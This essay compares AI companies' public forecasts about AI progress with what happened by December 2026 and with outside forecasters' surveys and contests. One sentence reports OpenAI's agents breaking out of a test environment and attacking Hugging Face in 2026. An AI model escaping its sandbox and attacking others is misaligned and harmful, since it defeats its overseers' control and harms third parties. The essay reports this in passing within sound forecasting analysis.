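Greenblatt's estimate therefore looks about right, and it describes something close to OpenAI's intern. He had no influence over the result and no access to OpenAI's internal plans. So OpenAI's success shows that the company could deliver what it promised, but not that its leaders forecast progress better than a well-informed outsider.

OpenAI might also miss its 2028 goal on purpose. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on safety standards. If OpenAI had not built an AI researcher by March 2028 because it slowed down, the forecast would still be wrong, but the miss would be poor evidence that insiders overestimate the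 technology. A scorer could record the reason alongside the miss, but accept it only if the company announced the slowdown before the deadline, because any company could claim afterwards that it had chosen to be late.

### What Anthropic meant by "powerful AI"

Anthropic's forecast was much more ambitious. Greenblatt quotes Dario Amodei's description of powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could also do anything a person can do through a computer, and work alone for days or weeks at a time. A company could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

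Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance by early 2027, because progress would have to run far ahead of every trend he trusted. He thought that would probably require a breakthrough in methods, and that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in automating software engineering happen about once a decade. He took several objections seriously, including that AI would speed up AI research long before it could do all of it, so past trends would underestimate progress. He replied that AI can help engineers a great deal before overall progress speeds up much.

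Greenblatt knew of no intermediate forecasts from Anthropic apart from Amodei's remarks about code, so he made his own schedule. He took *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research, and shortened its timeline to 60% of the original. People could check the resulting milestones month by month, well before the forecast itself fell due.

### How much faster Anthropic's research became

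The best evidence about Greenblatt's objection comes from METR, which Anthropic allowed to study its internal data and interview its staff for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

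Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

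METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's old rate of progress was 1 and its new rate is 2, its rate without AI's help would be about 1.2. In late 2025 Greenblatt expected AI to make research engineering perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, which would speed up research as a whole by less. On METR's central estimate, AI's effect was larger and came sooner than he expected. He was right that Anthropic's date was too ambitious for the trends he could see at the time, but he seems to have underestimated how soon AI would start to change them.

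Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR's estimate is still better evidence than the opinions of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing, since people find it hard to judge how much AI is helping them.

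The assessment also showed that Anthropic had understated its progress in a public report in August, which described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public statement was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

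METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by July. A company can have a reason to be conservative when a higher figure would mean crossing a safety threshold, though critics usually assume that AI companies gain by exaggerating.

### The forecast in December 2026

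Greenblatt's schedule makes it possible to compare the forecast with events, although some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI:

| Month | Needed for powerful AI by March 2027, according to Greenblatt | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI completes most engineering tasks that take a day; engineers work 1.8 times as fast | OpenAI's agents completed 13% of 4-to-8-hour tasks unaided; Anthropic's research staff thought AI made them about four times as productive |
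| September 2026 | AI completes most engineering tasks that take many months; engineers work 5 times as fast | OpenAI's agents completed 35% of 4-to-8-hour tasks unaided in October |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August |

AI was far behind this schedule in what it could do alone. It was closer, and perhaps ahead for a time, in how much it helped people, though the staff's estimate of their own productivity was probably too high. At least one milestone seems to have come early. Under the schedule, AI would usually complete enormous, easily checked software projects in October or November 2026, and Greenblatt found in spring 2026 that it could often do so already.

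Anthropic's figure of 26% is the strongest evidence that the forecast might still come true. The company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led under human supervision. In February, the share had been less than 1%. New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds, p/(1 − p) for a share p, multiply by a constant factor each period. As Claude's share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, the odds rose about 35-fold. Another 35-fold rise would take the share to about 92% by February 2027, almost exactly when Anthropic expected powerful AI.

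This is a poor reason to expect it by then. The first quarter of the work probably included the parts that were easiest to hand over, and the rest includes the kind of judgement that models lacked in METR's and Epoch AI's tests. METR also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

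Readers of METR's assessment generally concluded that full automation was closer than they had thought. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help, less than a year away. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also moved his expectations strongly towards an earlier date, but he thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later, though it hadn't prevented a doubling so far.

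By December, AI met part of Amodei's description. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's newest model had solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the business professor Ethan Mollick called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". That unevenness counts against the forecast, because Amodei described AI that could do a smart employee's whole job. AI that solves open problems in physics but can't reliably plan a small experiment doesn't fit that description.

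The forecast was not yet due in December 2026, so it has no final error. AI will probably take over nearly all AI research later than Anthropic predicted. If that happens in late 2027, Anthropic will have been less than a year too early, on a forecast it made almost two years ahead. If it happens in 2030, the error will be about three years. Anthropic may also slow down deliberately. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, early enough for a scorer to take this into account if the company follows through.

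The public might not get an answer until after Greenblatt's cut-off of July 2027, because a company can use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

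## How outside forecasters did over the same years

How good a company's forecast was depends partly on how well others did. Since 2016, several organisations have asked researchers, experienced forecasters and interested readers to predict AI's progress, and have compared their answers with what happened. The respondents usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, sometimes by years. Their results on other questions were more mixed, and they rarely answered the same questions as company executives.

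### Two surveys of researchers

Katja Grace sent her 2016 survey to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Company researchers publish there too, so not every respondent was an outsider. The 352 who replied estimated the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of having reached each of 32 milestones.

Alexander graded the median answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come early and six late. He saw no consistent bias in either direction. The early ones included transcribing speech and writing a simple sorting program in Python, which each came four or five years earlier than forecast.

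His count is flawed because a milestone forecast for 2026 could already count as early in 2023 but could not yet count as late. Rethink Priorities avoided this problem by calculating how many milestones AI should have reached by February 2023 if the researchers' probabilities were right. The expected number was about nine, and AI had reached ten.

The same analysis gave the researchers a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities:

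Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner, so their dates were about right on average. But 0.21 is only a little better than 0.25, so they were much better at judging AI's overall pace than at telling which milestones it would reach. AI moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

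These scores also depend on who does the grading. Alexander judged that AI had learned to write a good high school history essay in 2023, the year the researchers had expected. Rethink Priorities judged earlier that year that it hadn't, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different respondents, and their forecasts did far worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and none came later, but none could have been late by 2023 because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024. The better evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. With 32 milestones, well-judged forecasts should produce about three that early.

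Some of these forecasts were for milestones that AI had already reached. The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected a program to beat professional poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a delay that sounds sensible for a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's date moved back by three years, although six years had passed. If he is right, the 2016 group may have done well because AI happened to reach many tasks that sounded moderately hard about six years after the survey.

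Both groups made their largest errors on mathematics. The median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems as hard as those in top journals was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second. Judged by the results of 2026, those forecasts were 40 and 11 years too late. However, Rethink Priorities labels the milestone "Prove and generate top theorems", and if AI has to think of the theorems as well as prove them, solving problems that people posed is not quite enough.

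### Steinhardt's contest on the MATH benchmark

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, helped to create MATH, the benchmark of school contest problems that Alexander Wei also made a forecast about in 2021. That August, when the best model solved 6.9% of the problems, Steinhardt's group paid for a public contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score on four dates:

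| Date | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | About 95% by September 2024 |
| June 2025 | 52% | Over 97%, on a 500-problem version |

The forecasters expected AI to pass 50% around mid-2025, but it did so in mid-2022, about three years earlier. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop that progress had been much faster than predicted.

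The result in the first row is partly luck. A Google model called Minerva set the 50.3% record on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast fell due. If the forecast had fallen due a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, it would have looked too optimistic. A single score on a single date can easily mislead, but the later rows leave no doubt about the direction.

The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, so perhaps the contestants didn't try very hard. Steinhardt could check this because he had also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. They gave only about a one in four chance that AI would score above 50.3% by 2026. AI reached that score in 2022.

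The contest covered three other benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, AI scored 67.5% in 2022 against a forecast of 57.1%. It did slightly better than forecast at recognising actions in videos. But it did worse than forecast, 66.6% against 70.4%, at classifying images altered to fool it, a capability that matters for safety.

Outsiders could also learn from their mistakes. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU, and Metaculus forecasters were about as accurate. They were all forecasting only a year ahead and had just seen how suddenly a score could jump.

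### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning to each other and could win rewards for accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

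| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought the olympiad medal very unlikely. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance, almost the same as Paul Christiano had a year earlier, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Under the scoring rule from Christiano's bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the experts gained log₂(8.6 / 2.3), or about 1.9 bits, over the superforecasters. Neither group did well on any of the four results, but these were not independent surprises, since the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them.

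The tournament's forecasters were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about climate technology in forecasts made over the same months, which suggests that they were not simply cautious about all new technology. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

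Some of the superforecasters' caution about AI was a deliberate correction for past over-optimism. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* lists the arguments that teams gave for expecting advanced AI later, including the poor record of earlier AI forecasts, failed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others, and an optimistic bias on Metaculus. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Any forecasters who adjusted for this bias in autumn 2022 did so just before ChatGPT came out.

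The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to the whole tournament. Over all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the typical member of either group didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, extending a trend takes no inside knowledge, so an executive who wants credit for foresight ought to beat both that rule and the superforecasters.

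The participants also forecast when advanced AI would arrive. The question defined it as a single system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test and answer difficult programming questions. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, although only nine AI experts answered. The superforecasters did badly on the benchmarks, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so the benchmark results are weak evidence of who is right about those risks.

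### AI Digest's survey for 2025

The most detailed comparison covers a single year. AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results for all 421 respondents:

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
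| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

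Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were clearly too low and one was too high. The respondents had expected very fast progress, so being nearly right was an achievement. However, halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, twelve times the previous record. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) points out that the median respondent before the announcement had predicted a score below 24% for the end of 2025. o3 had therefore passed that forecast before 2025 began. The final median of 40% looks very accurate largely because later respondents knew about o3.

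OpenAI's staff had a brief insider's advantage because they knew o3's score before the company published it. After that, anyone could use the score.

The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Many respondents thought companies would hesitate to report high scores on a hacking test because these might bring unwelcome attention. AI Digest had also given them an outdated record of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Starting from 45%, that gain would have produced a forecast of 72% instead of 62%, so the outdated record could account for half of the 20-point error.

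On SWE-bench Verified, a similar problem may have made forecasts too high. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, and some respondents started from that figure. AI Digest didn't count that result as a record because, by its account, it was the best of five attempts. The record for single attempts that December was 62%, so those respondents started about ten points too high. The median forecast was too high by less than that, seven points.

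Faulty starting points explain less of the error on revenue. At the end of 2024, the companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected it to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

The respondents underestimated the industry's sales but overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem to rise to 2%, but it barely moved. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

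Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. According to Epoch AI, all three ratings rose. Many respondents had wrongly doubted that a model could give useful help to novices trying to make such weapons. However, OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, and it rewrote the rating system in April 2025. AI Digest thought the weapons question could no longer have a clear answer after that change.

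AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to repeat the exercise, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Those forecasts cover all of 2026, so nobody can give them a final score until the year ends.

### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third among the 421 respondents. In mid-January 2026 she made ten new predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she named a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored them early, on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), her newsletter:

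| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
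| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a story game as good as the best-loved ones | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead of schedule in mathematics and roughly on schedule in organising and video.

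A simple count makes her forecasts look better than she thought. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage five of the ten tasks by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). About 60% of the time had passed by 13 August, so one might have expected three successes by then. AI had managed three, or four with the mathematics paper. Ten tasks are too few to rule out her estimate, and a count ignores how easily AI passed some of them. She had firmer evidence that her forecasts were too low from a separate one, on the length of software task that AI can complete half the time. That forecast already looked much too low by early March.

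The paper is the hardest of the ten to judge. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper unaided. The 372 papers OpenAI published in October have weakened that objection.

In a year when AI solved famous problems in mathematics, Cotra could find no example of it organising a birthday party from start to finish, even though she felt it had every component skill required. She thought a wedding would expose its unreliability and poor judgement even more. As she acknowledged, her list of tasks probably makes AI look more capable than it is, because she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI.

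Cotra mentions that several people whose opinions she respects told her in January that her predictions were somewhat too bullish, so if she was too cautious, they were even more so.

### Were the insiders closer?

When outsiders were wrong about benchmarks, they usually predicted too little progress, whereas insiders who were wrong about coding predicted too much. An insider can therefore be too optimistic and still come closer to the truth than the typical outsider. Checking whether that has happened requires cases in which both groups forecast the same thing at about the same time, and there are very few.

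SWE-bench Verified offers the best comparison between industry and outside forecasts. Dario Amodei's forecast of about 90% was nine points too high, and the median answer to AI Digest's survey, which opened less than three weeks later, was seven points too high. The two-point difference is too small to matter, especially because Amodei spoke before OpenAI announced o3 and many of the survey's respondents answered afterwards.

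The two groups also agreed about the Millennium Prize problems, and both were too cautious. In mid-2025 Wei, at OpenAI, thought the problems were "very far away". That year the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a new panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it plans to question repeatedly over three years (*Introducing LEAP*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to, by 2040. If the yearly chance stays constant, that implies even odds by about 2036. AI solved one in 2026, about ten years sooner.

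The olympiad medal is a less fair comparison, because OpenAI's sceptical researcher was forecasting only two months ahead with plenty of inside evidence, while the superforecasters were forecasting nearly three years ahead.

Most of the disagreement between insiders and outsiders is about broader targets, which have no results yet. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the panel's new forecasts of when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

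Anthropic expected "powerful AI", a broadly similar target, by early 2027, while the panel's median expert expected it by 2050. Anthropic will have been closer if AI reaches the target before mid-2038, the midpoint between the two dates, even though its forecast could be off by up to eleven years. This comparison is generous to Anthropic because the panel's date is so late. Ryan Greenblatt, whose expected date fell between the two, would be closer than both if such systems arrived in the early 2030s.

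How well outsiders appear to have done also depends on which outsiders are compared. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. 73% said they had some experience in AI. Their outlook is closer to that of Anthropic's staff than to that of the 2022 superforecasters. Their good results are evidence that people who expect rapid progress can forecast benchmarks well, whether or not they work at an AI company. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did at least as well as those who expected it sooner, so short timelines don't explain the group's accuracy.

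The superforecasters were more independent of the industry, and they underestimated AI the most. They were also forecasting two or three years ahead instead of one, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from their independence and how much from the longer lead time.

Benchmarks may make outsiders look more pessimistic than they are about AI in general. Researchers tend to build a benchmark from tasks that current models fail, so the score starts low and has much more room to rise than to fall. Companies then work to raise the score, as several of AI Digest's respondents noted about SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders expected too much or were about right on public concern about AI and on how well models plan weddings, which companies don't train models to improve.

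The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the tournament's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low, and describes the panel's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks as low again. The panel's experts and superforecasters disagree widely, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expect AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute plans to find out which panel members are most accurate on questions like this, and then examine their views on other questions.

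## Counting the hits and the misses together

By early December 2026, 15 checkable forecasts by people at AI companies had fallen due. AI fell behind 40% to 86% of them, depending on how strictly one reads their wording, and clearly beat none. This is evidence of optimism bias, but it is weaker than the percentages alone would be, because there are few forecasts, four of them are Elon Musk's, and the result depends a good deal on the rule for choosing them.

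### Lists that can give only one answer

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 predictions that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. In 42 of them, the forecaster expected too much too soon. The other two came from sceptics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the deep-learning era to end by 2020, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus underestimated chess programs in the 1960s. Keenable included a prediction only if its deadline had passed and a later assessment showed that it had failed. The list therefore excludes forecasts that came true, which makes it weak evidence of bias among forecasters in general.

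The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has the same limitation. It marks each entry as either falsified or open, so it has no category for forecasts that came true.

Someone could just as easily compile the opposite list, containing only forecasts that were too cautious, from David Levy on Go, Mohammed AlQuraishi on proteins and the Metaculus crowd on the mathematics olympiad. That list would be equally useless for estimating how often forecasters err in each direction.

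The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, is a better model. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them all. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Someone who saw only the hits or only the misses couldn't work out this rate. The report also has a page highlighting its best predictions, which includes the full totals.

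Even this record has weaknesses. Benaich's team both writes and grades the predictions, and an investor in AI benefits from a reputation for foresight. The partial grades also leave a lot of room for judgement. The 2025 predictions had two hits, five partials and three misses, which gives a score of 20% if partials count as misses and 45% if they count as half. Many of the predictions are about company deals, chips or governments, and the team did worse on investment and geopolitics (38% each) than on research (63%).

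The format also can't show AI developments arriving early, because it records only whether an event happens within the year. It can show them arriving late, and the team found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which did happen, but later than predicted.

Tallies can also be selective because they favor forecasts that drew attention. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) sets out to record "the loudest public predictions" about AI, and by August 2026 it had counted one hit and four misses. The misses were by Geoffrey Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman. The hit was an AI gold medal at the olympiad, which the site credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, although he had said only that the chance was more than 16%.

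*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts for 2025 were also too optimistic, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive results. The same probably applies to the field's early history. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the hype of the 1950s came from a few prominent people, while others, such as the mathematician Claude Shannon, were much more cautious. Shannon's caution is much less well known than Simon's chess forecast.

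### A rule for choosing forecasts

To limit this kind of selection, a forecast has to meet five conditions before anyone looks at how it turned out:

- The forecaster worked at or led a company building that kind of system. This excludes Musk's 2020 claim that AI would be "vastly smarter" than people within five years, because he had no company building general AI at the time.
- The forecast was public before the outcome. This excludes the doubts about an olympiad gold medal that OpenAI's researchers recalled afterwards on a podcast.
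- It named a date or a rate. Demis Hassabis's confidence about protein folding did neither.
- Published evidence can show whether AI reached the target.
- The date had passed by 5 December 2026.

The last condition excludes some successful forecasts. Altman forecast that 2026 would bring AI capable of "novel insights", and it did, but his deadline is the end of December. Including the 2026 forecasts that have already come true, while waiting to see about the others, would bias the count towards hits.

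Two forecasts count as one if they were made on the same occasion about nearly the same target. Amodei's predictions that AI would write 90% of code and then essentially all of it are therefore listed in one row.

This count excludes outsiders' forecasts, even those that AI beat by decades, because they don't excuse a chief executive who promised something else too soon. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, gives an extreme example in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem. Their median date was around 2054, and AI did it in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

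Each forecast is then judged on two readings of its target. The strict reading is the full sense an ordinary listener would have understood, and the generous reading is the narrowest sense the words allow. A central estimate counts as on time if AI reached the target within two months of the date or range the forecaster gave. A deadline counts as met only if AI reached the target by that date.

### Musk on driving and general AI

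In October 2016 Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that the first to do so arrived on 22 January 2026, on a trip organised by its owner, not Tesla. The car covered 3,081 miles in just over 58 hours, and the system disengaged only once, when the owner accidentally touched the wheel. The forecast error is about +97 months. Another Tesla had already driven from Los Angeles to South Carolina, but counting that trip as "coast to coast" would reduce the error by only a few weeks.

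Musk made a bigger promise in April 2019, when he expected cars that needed no attention from a driver, and a million robotaxis, by 2020. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the launch meant to fulfil this promise was still planned for the coming months, starting in Texas. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin that year, but with safety staff in the cars, and Keenable counts this as another miss. By September 2026, the company had begun running Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin.

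On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that driverless Teslas would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, points out that Cybercabs still operate only inside mapped boundaries, and that the version of self-driving approved in nine EU countries requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla's shares cost about 196 times the earnings that analysts expect for 2027, so investors who pay that price are assuming Musk is right about the timing. This is the best example for the incentive view, because investors still pay for Musk's promises after he has been wrong about the same technology for almost a decade.

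In April 2024, Musk, by then also running the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes this version, while BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes a looser one from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years". The looser deadline passed in April 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* judged the forecast mostly false but hard to evaluate, because AI's abilities are so uneven. The unevenness grew in 2026, when AI solved famous open problems in mathematics but could not reliably plan a small experiment. A person smarter than everyone else could presumably do both, so the forecast counts as late by either deadline.

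### Radiologists and office workers

Hinton, who was then at Google, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". His forecast counts as late because this advice made sense only if AI could do most of the job by 2021, and if it could, hospitals would probably not still have had a serious shortage of radiologists in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. But headcount is not quite what he forecast, since AI could be better at reading scans while hospitals still hired more radiologists to keep up with demand.

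Altman's forecast about office work is harder to judge. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". A year later Newport concluded that this hadn't happened outside programming. He described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Programming is a large exception, though. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that by October 2025 AI was writing about half of the finished code at Anthropic, which surely changed the company's output. Altman had promised only the "first" agents, so on a generous reading he was on time. But the examples given by Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, support the strict reading. He had illustrated the idea with filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms, the kind of task that agents were failing at.

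A less familiar forecast also counts as a success under the same rule. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic forecast that models would be able to "autonomously work for full days", meaning eight working hours, by mid-2026. By that spring they could do so on software that is easy to check, and Greenblatt found that they often completed enormous projects of this kind. Todd adds that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time on METR's tests reached three hours in April, which most forecasters had expected only at the end of the year. On OpenAI's everyday research tasks, however, agents still couldn't finish most tasks of that length without help in October. Schrittwieser's forecast was therefore on time for the kind of work that suits AI best, but too early for work in general.

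### Amodei's warning to the Senate

On 25 July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he reported that models could already supply some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the models of two to three years later (July 2025 to July 2026), he warned of "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if developers didn't put guardrails in place.

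The absence of an attack since then doesn't refute him, because he was forecasting what AI could do without guardrails, and developers have added them. One outcome also can't show that a risk wasn't substantial.

On the strict reading, AI should have been able to take a novice through the entire process by the end of the window. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a randomised trial of the practical part, in which 4 of 77 novices with access to AI completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of five individual tasks.

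The trial gives no sign that the models of mid-2025 supplied all the missing pieces. But those models date from the very start of Amodei's window, and AI improved a great deal before it ended, so the strict verdict on his forecast is unresolved.

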